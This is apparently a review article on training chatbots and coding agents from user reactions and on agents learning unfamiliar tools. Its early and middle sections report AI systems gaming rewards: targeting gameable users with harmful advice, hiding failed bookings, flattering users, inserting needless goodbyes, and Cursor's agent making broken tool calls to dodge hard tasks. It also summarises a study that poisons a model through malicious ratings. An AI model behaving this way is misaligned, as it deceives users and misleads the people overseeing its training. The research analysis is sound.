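The judge caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy talk and political questions. But in the conversations that passed, slightly worse advice still earned higher ratings, and the chatbot learned from these to give much worse advice than any it had trained on. By the end of the therapy experiment, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation, so it would have worked much better as a filter on the answers that users receive. Removing the worst examples from training isn't enough if, among those that remain,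 more harmful answers still get higher ratings.

In booking help, the judge filtered out false confirmations, so the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, after the tool failed to provide information about a film festival pass, the chatbot told the user that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The judge often missed this, even though it had access to the error message and was instructed to treat hiding errors as deceptive. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged them because of a technical fault.

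In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared this to a game of "whack a mole", since removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive for another. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that the developer could exclude their ratings. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the chatbot's reasoning sometimes identified the traits that made users gameable, but the team had not tested it. Such a filter might also discard honest complaints from the people most at risk.

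### How far the results apply to real products

The experiments used simulated users, a small model from 2024 and situations that rewarded harmful answers. Outside the simulations, booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take risks often regret them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, but argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. They repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and found the same kinds of harm. An earlier training method that imitated the best-rated conversations produced similar results, though less reliably.

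Williams and colleagues argue that testing this on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical, so they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. They expect real users to be easier to manipulate than paid evaluators because a chatbot knows more about them. That is a good argument about targeting, but users also experience the consequences of a chatbot's answers. Someone who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation may then give the chatbot a thumbs-down, and the simulation did not record this later feedback.

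The reply is a convincing argument that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but the experiments can't show how common such harm would be. They also don't test slow changes to a user's beliefs. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase harm beyond the level seen with one or two turns.

### Larger models and more realistic users

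In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They left out booking help and made half of the users in each setting gameable. They also rewrote some of the advice and political questions so that a user's style indicated whether they were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its answers to gameable users were than its answers to the others.

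Larger models did less of this targeting in therapy talk but more of it in the other two settings. The rank correlation between size and targeting (on a scale from −1 to 1) was −0.84 for therapy talk, 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for political questions. Further experiments linked this difference between settings to features such as whether the chatbot played a therapist and whether it had to infer that a user was gameable. Larger models could also earn high ratings in therapy talk without encouraging the harmful behaviour, because the simulated users rated overall satisfaction, which a kind tone or a more personal answer could raise.

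Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to target users. The exception was a sycophancy test in the advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic before training did much less targeting (correlation −0.87). The test is therefore more useful for choosing a model than it was for detecting harm after training in the original experiments.

The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated of many conversations, so even a rare harmful answer could become a training example. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. With only five answers per prompt, a model that almost never gives harmful advice is unlikely to produce any for training to reward. They found that this protection disappears when models train on answers they didn't write.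 Training a model on its own answers (on-policy data) therefore has a safety advantage, even though it also allows the model to influence its own ratings.

This follow-up makes it less likely that the original results were peculiar to one model, but none of its models was newer than Llama 3 and its users were still simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares real and simulated users, suggests that the use of simulated users could matter. Its simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so in its next reply, but with real people each side's sycophancy increased the other's. Experiments with simulated users could therefore overestimate how easily people give approval and underestimate how much sycophancy can escalate in a long conversation.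 The difference probably had less effect on Williams and colleagues' results, because their conversations were so short.

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot trained on simulated ratings also misled real people. This result supports using simulated users to study hidden information, though it doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to target vulnerable people.

### Users who rate dishonestly

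Users can also cause harm through their ratings. Some praise answers that break a chatbot's safety rules, as in a real conversation reproduced in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Others might try to plant a false claim or a dangerous behavior in the next version of the model.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could do this using only prompts and ratings. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them malicious. One goal was to make the model treat an imaginary animal as real. Given a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. With false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

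Honest ratings did little to offset the malicious ones. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But the ordinary examples came from a general dataset and probably had little to do with the false claims.

The false facts appeared much less often when the model had to write its own answer. In most of these tests, it went back to what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it repeated the planted claims in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of its solutions after training on the original mixture of 2,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override its knowledge.

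Training with DPO instead of KTO also produced some false answers, but at much lower rates (11% when the model chose between two statements and 5% when it wrote its own answer). The researchers call the two methods comparable, which seems too strong given these figures. They tested only small open models and couldn't examine the defences that commercial developers may have, such as checks for suspicious accounts. Without such defences, programming assistants look like the most urgent concern, because the insecure code still worked and a user might well give it a thumbs-up.

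## Results from products trained on their users' reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have all trained released products on the reactions of real users. In each case the reactions they measured improved, but problems appeared too. Meta's chatbot began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, and Cursor's coding agent learned to sabotage its own attempts at hard tasks. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because it flattered people. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to measure and what to publish.

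### Training for hearts at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned these hearts into a reward. They wanted a signal that was clearly positive, plentiful and linked to long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but Meta AI has enough users that this still produces many hearts.

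To check whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how many prompts and image requests each person sent on that first day. A ten-percentage-point increase in a user's ratio of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The same increase in thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds.

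These are only correlations, and people who already like a product are more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be very small at realistic rates. The most successful version of the chatbot raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, which would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, assuming the ratio covers all replies.

The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. The researchers built it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They included extra replies with hearts to bring these to 10% of the examples. Every other reply counted as a negative example, although a missing heart is weak evidence against a reply when nearly all replies lack one.

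Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time. When it scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed in earlier A/B tests. This makes P[Love] useful for forecasting, but Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that a reward model can become much less accurate once a policy trains against it.

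P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset those low scores.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Paid annotators' comparisons supplied the data for the first two. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit the change. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts varied:

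| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The figures for hearts come from an A/B test that gave each version at least a million prompts. Per million replies, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the increase over the baseline is 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The true uncertainty is greater because some prompts came from the same people, so the moderate version's gain could be due to chance. The aggressive version's gain is probably real.

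Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The standard formula for turning scores into preferences implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. These losses are modest, but they don't support the paper's statement that training raised hearts by 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

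### Why saying goodbye earned hearts

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, and P[Love] learned this pattern. The pattern held in past conversations, where a goodbye usually meant that the user was leaving, but the chatbot could write a goodbye at any time. When one user greeted it, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user repeatedly typed gibberish and got a goodbye almost every time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps the conversation going.

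The helpfulness model did little to prevent this because it scored answers to a different set of prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward if the user was leaving, but not if the user had just said hello.

However, goodbyes explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If a goodbye doubles a reply's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of replies with goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to total hearts. Much of the rest probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks but hardly changed in length.

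It is much harder to tell whether the cheerful tone was an improvement. In one example, a user was having a bad day, and the baseline offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. The version trained for hearts also offered to listen, but instead of asking the question, it said that tough times are temporary and listed places to get help. Someone who wanted to talk might have preferred the question. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Relationships were also among the topics where Sharma and colleagues most often found conversations that might distort users' beliefs or decisions, so more hearts there are weak evidence that the responses became more valuable to users.

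The lower weight reduced reward hacking without removing it. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not say goodbye over and over, but the moderate version's rate of goodbyes still almost tripled. They recommend trying several weights to find one that works. They found the goodbyes by reading replies, which they admit is impractical on a large scale, and a less obvious habit could easily be missed.

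### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated users' anger. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

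OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the failure a week later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI already trained its models on many rewards, for qualities such as correctness and safety. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. User feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, and memory sometimes made the effects worse.

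A hypothetical example shows how changing the weight of users' thumbs ratings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below an honest one, while the thumbs ratings score it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.05 points higher overall. If their weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher. Weakening the main reward could have the same result without any change to the thumbs ratings, so they were one probable cause among several. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered.

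Before release, the updated model did well on fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company released the update despite the experts' impressions because users had responded well.

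The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. Meta's trial had the same weakness, since it used heart reactions both to train the chatbot and to judge it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously, and their account differs from the company's in two ways. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The reporters also describe a single cause, giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. The two accounts agree that the company overruled its experts because of the A/B results. According to four employees, those results included a higher chance that users would come back each day.

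Users complained publicly as soon as the update came out. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained of "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went no further back because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

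### OpenAI's use of feedback since the rollback

In its first statement, quoted by Engadget, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help if users eventually find out that the advice was bad. But the withdrawn version had also made people more likely to return, so a company that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits might still have released it. Later ratings also might not reflect the harm to users who still believe what the chatbot told them, as in Anthropic's logs.

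OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of difficult conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

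Those A/B tests are better evidence than the ones from April because they measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies, not whether users liked the replies. The improvement could still be smaller than it looks if OpenAI used the same grader in training and testing. Two outside studies also found progress, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report in the Wall Street Journal. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which is the subject of at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm.

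OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it still learns from users. It released GPT-5 with a router, a program that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on users' preferences, when they switch models and whether answers are correct. The router has fewer opportunities to flatter people than a chatbot does because it doesn't write the answers, but it could still learn to choose the more agreeable model.

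OpenAI also uses complaints to find hard test questions. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors. A separate model with web access checks the new answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on this test than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made about 30% fewer. This seems a safer use of feedback than rewarding a thumbs-up, because users show OpenAI where its models go wrong but a new answer can't score well just by pleasing them.

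Commercial pressure could still push OpenAI back towards training for user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Programmers can usually check a code suggestion more easily than a chatbot's user can check advice. Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit of a programmer, who presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

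Suppose Cursor wants to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so showing nothing is better. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

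A company could instead train a second model to hide suggestions that users will probably reject. Jain cites evidence that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used such a filter in 2022. Cursor preferred to train the Tab model itself, which had already learned a lot about code.

This training requires on-policy data, so before each update Cursor releases the latest version to users and collects their reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

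The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept 253, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. As with Tencent's Echo, though, a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

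### Updating a coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete larger jobs on request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer. This causes a train-test mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. To reduce this mismatch, Cursor began training Composer on real users' responses as well.

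In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new model on benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if no score has fallen significantly. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays nearly on-policy. Each update needs a large amount of data because the rewards are noisy.

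In an A/B test, this training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. The rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the sample size or margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable they are. Both measure users' immediate reactions, which Cursor was already using as a reward. The faster responses are useful if Composer didn't save time by attempting less.

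### How broken tool calls avoided a penalty

Composer did learn to avoid difficult tasks during training. Cursor originally discarded examples with tool calls in the wrong format, which the software rejects. Composer therefore received no penalty for these broken calls, and it learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and p is the chance of success. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Cursor has not published its own.) The expected reward for a real attempt is

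p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A discarded attempt is worth 0, so a broken call pays whenever p is below one half. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples:

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call before the fix | Broken call after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

After the fix, even a small chance of success makes a real attempt the better choice.

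The model can learn this habit without planning to. When a real attempt fails, training makes similar attempts less likely and other actions more likely, including broken calls. Cursor has removed broken calls from the data, so training never penalizes them. On hard tasks, where most real attempts fail, broken calls gradually become more common.

Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing also earns 0. Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when it would probably be wrong, and the programmer can keep typing. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug gets nothing useful from a broken call.

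### Needless clarifying questions

Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is often right, for example when a user says "delete the old accounts" without explaining which ones are old. But the reward never made editing the better choice once the request was clear enough. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

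The company has not published the new formula, but a simple one shows what it needs to do. Suppose asking a question costs c, and the answer raises the chance of success from p to q. If the reward covers the whole task, asking is worthwhile when

(2q − 1) − c > 2p − 1, or 2(q − p) > c

With a penalty of 0.2, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Asking which accounts are old might raise it from 40% to 90%, which is easily enough, but asking whether the user really wants a bug fixed might not raise it at all. The original reward didn't include this comparison, so a question could increase the reward even when its answer was useless.

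### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit mistakes anywhere in the process of collecting and scoring data. But they argue that hacking is harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. Each attempted hack therefore effectively becomes a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

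The last point is true almost by definition, since a reward that captured exactly what users want could not be hacked in a simulation either. In practice, the argument depends on whether users' objections correct the reward when it is wrong. They did not do so automatically in Cursor's own examples, where engineers had to find both faults and change the training themselves. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor had discarded the examples that contained them. It discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

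OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support, since public complaints revealed within days the flattery that the company's tests had missed. But users in the A/B test had preferred the flattering version, and people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it. Real users can also miss the kind of deception seen with simulated users, such as a chatbot hiding a failed booking. Real users therefore make cheating harder when they notice and dislike it, but may otherwise reward it.

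### Checks before release

Because a reward can be wrong, each company also tests new versions before releasing them to everyone. These tests can reveal a wrong reward only if they measure something different from it. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of Cursor's method built by the open-source project RLinf. It trains a coding assistant on accepted and rejected suggestions, then releases the new version if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. The test can catch a training run that failed to raise acceptance, but not one that raised it in the wrong way. Han and colleagues propose using P[Love] to block versions that would get fewer hearts, but they recommend combining it with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

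Frequent updates can also let small declines add up. If each update made Composer edit code 1% less often, and there was an update every five hours, the rate would be almost 30% lower after a week. If the tests couldn't detect a 1% change, comparing each version with the one before would miss this decline, so a company also needs to compare new versions with a fixed older one.

Different checks can also disagree. OpenAI found that in simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm were safe, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies in a trial with real users, and it released the model while promising to investigate the difference. This decision was better grounded than the one in April 2025 because the trial counted bad replies rather than users' approval. But replies about self-harm are a small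 part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a trial has to be very large to rule out a modest increase in bad ones.

### How easily users can check the result

The products differ in how much a user can find out before reacting:

| Product | Reaction | What the user can check at the time | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Whether it is the edit they wanted | None |
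| Cursor Composer | Keeping edits, complaining | Whether the code runs and does the job | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Often only whether the answer sounds right | Flattery |
| Meta AI | Heart | Mostly whether the reply is pleasant | Needless goodbyes |

Feedback seems to work best for Tab, where users know what they were about to type and can quickly reject a bad suggestion. Composer's users can run its code, which made it harder for the model to earn reward by pleasing them with bad work. Its reported hacks instead exploited cases that the reward did not penalise. The chatbots could earn more reward by changing the tone of an answer without making the answer more accurate or useful. Engineers can add a missing penalty once they find the gap, as Cursor did, but a preference for flattery is harder to fix because it is part of the users' own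 reactions.

This comparison is only suggestive. The companies used different models and rewards, and Cursor may have had problems with Tab that it did not publish. Users who can run code also may not check it thoroughly.

Composer's advantage may also shrink as its tasks get longer. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help when the result is easy to test. But a longer task contains more steps that the user never sees, and an agent that hides an error in one of them could still get a good rating.

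## How agents learn unfamiliar tools by trying them

An agent can also learn from the software it operates, without waiting for a user's reaction. Suppose a travel company gives an agent a tool for looking up ferries. The documentation says only "Returns sailings from a port on a given date" and lists three inputs: port, date and start time. It omits that dates must begin with the day and that the tool never returns more than 20 sailings at once. A user asks how many ferries leave Bergen on 3 May 2027, and the agent makes four calls:

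| Call | Result | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen, 2027-05-03 | "Error: invalid date" | The format is wrong |
| Bergen, 03/05/2027 | 20 sailings, the last at 14:10 | The format works, but the date could be 3 May or 5 March |
| Bergen, 25/05/2027 | 20 sailings, the last at 14:10 | The day comes first, because there is no 25th month |
| Bergen, 03/05/2027, from 14:11 | 11 sailings | The first list for 3 May was incomplete |

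The agent answers that there are 31 ferries and writes a note: "Dates are day/month/year. Results stop at 20 without warning, so search again from the time of the last sailing." The next time, it can get the right answer in two calls.

The date format was easy to discover because the wrong format produced an error. The limit produced no error, so an agent that stopped after the second call would have answered 20. The agent found the limit only because it noticed that two different days had exactly 20 sailings each. Methods for learning tools are much better at finding constraints that produce errors than silent ones like the limit.

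They also differ in whether they keep what the agent learns as text, like the note above, or in the model's weights.

### Rewriting the documentation

*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to improve a tool's documentation without example tasks. A small language model makes a call, reads the output or error, analyzes what went wrong and tries again. Once a call works, the model writes a question that the call would answer. If it began with the question, it might choose one that the tool can't answer, or never find the right call.

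Each question's score is its quality rating, from 1 to 3, minus the agent's accuracy when answering it with the original documentation. This favors clear questions that the agent gets wrong. The method then rewrites the documentation in response to the agent's errors and keeps the version that helps the agent answer the most questions correctly. The agent receives this version and some of the worked examples, and its weights stay the same.

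In one test, the outdated documentation listed "start_date" and "end_date" as required inputs. Their real names were "from" and "to", and both were optional. The method found the correct names after several rounds of errors.

The researchers tested Play2Prompt on 310 queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of tool use, and 790 from StableToolBench, which covers 2,479 functions of online services. On BFCL, it raised average accuracy from 85.9% to 92.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 92.4% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. On StableToolBench, the gains were 6.4 points for Llama and 2.1 for GPT-4o. When the researchers deleted about half of the input descriptions in BFCL, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt brought it back to 87.3%.

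Play2Prompt would probably find the ferry tool's date format, but it could make the result limit harder to notice. It treats the tool's output as the correct answer, so it might generate the question "How many ferries leave Bergen on 3 May?" with the answer 20. Fang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guessing valid calls doesn't work for inputs such as long ID numbers, or access tokens that the agent has to get from another tool.

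*SynWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents practise using several tools together. A language model picks a group of tools, invents two or three scenarios that require all of them, and discards any that closely resemble earlier ones. The agent attempts the scenarios using a description of each tool and a general workflow, such as "check the inputs, call the tools in order, then handle any errors". The model then revises the descriptions and the workflow based on what went wrong.

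SynWorld uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to choose which version to revise. It treats each revision as a branch and can return to an earlier version that scored well or that it has rarely tried, so one bad edit doesn't spoil all later ones. The reward for a revision is the change in the agent's score.

SynWorld raised GPT-4-turbo's success rate on ToolBench, a collection of tasks for over 16,000 online tools, from 50.7% to 59.3% using 200 scenarios and 15 rounds of revision. DRAFT, which explores one tool at a time, reached 54.8%, and Self-Refine, which repeatedly revises the agent's prompt using feedback, reached 56.8%. Most of SynWorld's improvement came in the first ten rounds, and later revisions sometimes lowered the score.

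### Tools that nobody can fully describe

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools with poor documentation from tools that are too complex to document fully. Anyone who knows the ferry tool could write down its date format, but even the creators of a search engine can't predict how it will rank every page.

To test agents on poor documentation, the researchers took functions from BFCL, gave them meaningless names and removed some or all of their descriptions. To test agents on complex tools, they used chess and web research. In chess, the agent picks which of several unlabelled chess programs will move next, but can't choose the moves itself. In web research, each search tool covers an unnamed part of a large document collection.

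The ToolObserver method learns from attempts at real tasks instead of invented ones. When many tasks share the same tools, the agent first attempts a set of training tasks. An editor model reads these attempts in batches, together with the correct answers, and uses each batch to propose a new description of each tool. It then merges the proposals and keeps only rules that appear in several batches.

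When a tool is new, no training tasks or correct answers are available. The agent attempts the user's task, the editor revises the descriptions using the outputs and errors, and the agent tries again. This continues until the editor has nothing to change or reaches a fixed limit.

When GPT-5 started with no descriptions, it completed 80% of the BFCL tasks using ToolObserver and 44% using Play2Prompt. When it had descriptions of the functions but not of their inputs, it initially completed none, because it kept calling the functions without inputs. ToolObserver raised this to 86%, compared with 95% when GPT-5 had perfect documentation.

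The more complex tools were harder to learn. For chess, this table shows how often GPT-5 chose the best program for the position. For web research, it shows how many questions GPT-5 answered correctly:

| Task | No useful documentation | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | Perfect documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, with programs for different stages of the game | 23.5% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
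| Web research with specialised search tools | 18.1% | 17.9% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus a tool that searches everything | 21.8% | 15.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

In another chess test, the programs differed only in strength. GPT-5 always chose the strongest one when it had perfect documentation, but only 29% of the time with ToolObserver. With Play2Prompt, it kept choosing the second strongest, because the strongest had a vaguer description. Descriptions that differ in detail can therefore mislead an agent even if each one is accurate.

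In the hardest BFCL test, Play2Prompt also used about 1.7 million tokens for exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it explored hundreds of tools in advance. But the benchmark treats the tools in each BFCL task as new, so an agent can't reuse what it learned in another task. A company whose agents use the same 20 tools every day would need to explore them only once.

With the ferry tool, ToolObserver could learn the date format from the error message even without training tasks. It would probably miss the limit, because a list of 20 sailings looks like a success. Training tasks would supply the correct answer, 31, so the editor could look for the cause of the discrepancy.

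### Training on the results of exploration

Notes and examples take up space in the model's context every time it uses a tool. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, instead trained models on what an agent had found by trying tools. Their method, called simulated trial and error, used simulated user requests but sent the calls to 50 real services, including weather forecasts and search engines.

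For each service, ChatGPT invented a request, made up to four calls to fulfil it, and then judged whether it had succeeded. It did this 60 times, in 15 groups of four attempts. It could see every detail of earlier attempts in the same group, but from previous groups it saw only a list of requests and whether each had succeeded, with an instruction to try something different.

GPT-4 then removed invalid examples, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate the rest, without using a reward. Mistral-7B's share of correct calls rose from 30.1% to 76.8%, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4 without examples. Mistral-7B reached only 47.9% when given relevant examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. The test used new requests but the same 50 services, so it did not measure whether the models could learn new tools.

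Removing the memory of recent attempts lowered a trained Llama-2-7B model's accuracy from 73.3% to 53.9%. Without that memory, ChatGPT kept asking the weather service for forecasts by day of the week, a format the service didn't accept, because it couldn't see that the same kind of request had just failed.

Training on new tools also made the model forget earlier ones. When a model learned the services in four batches, its accuracy on the first batch fell from 80.6% to 1.7% after it learned the second. Adding a tenth of the earlier examples to each new round kept accuracy at 76.1%. A model can also retain outdated knowledge when a tool changes. If the ferry company adopts a new date format, a trained model may keep using the old one. Wang, Fang and colleagues left the unlearning of outdated tools to future work.

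### Training the habit of testing

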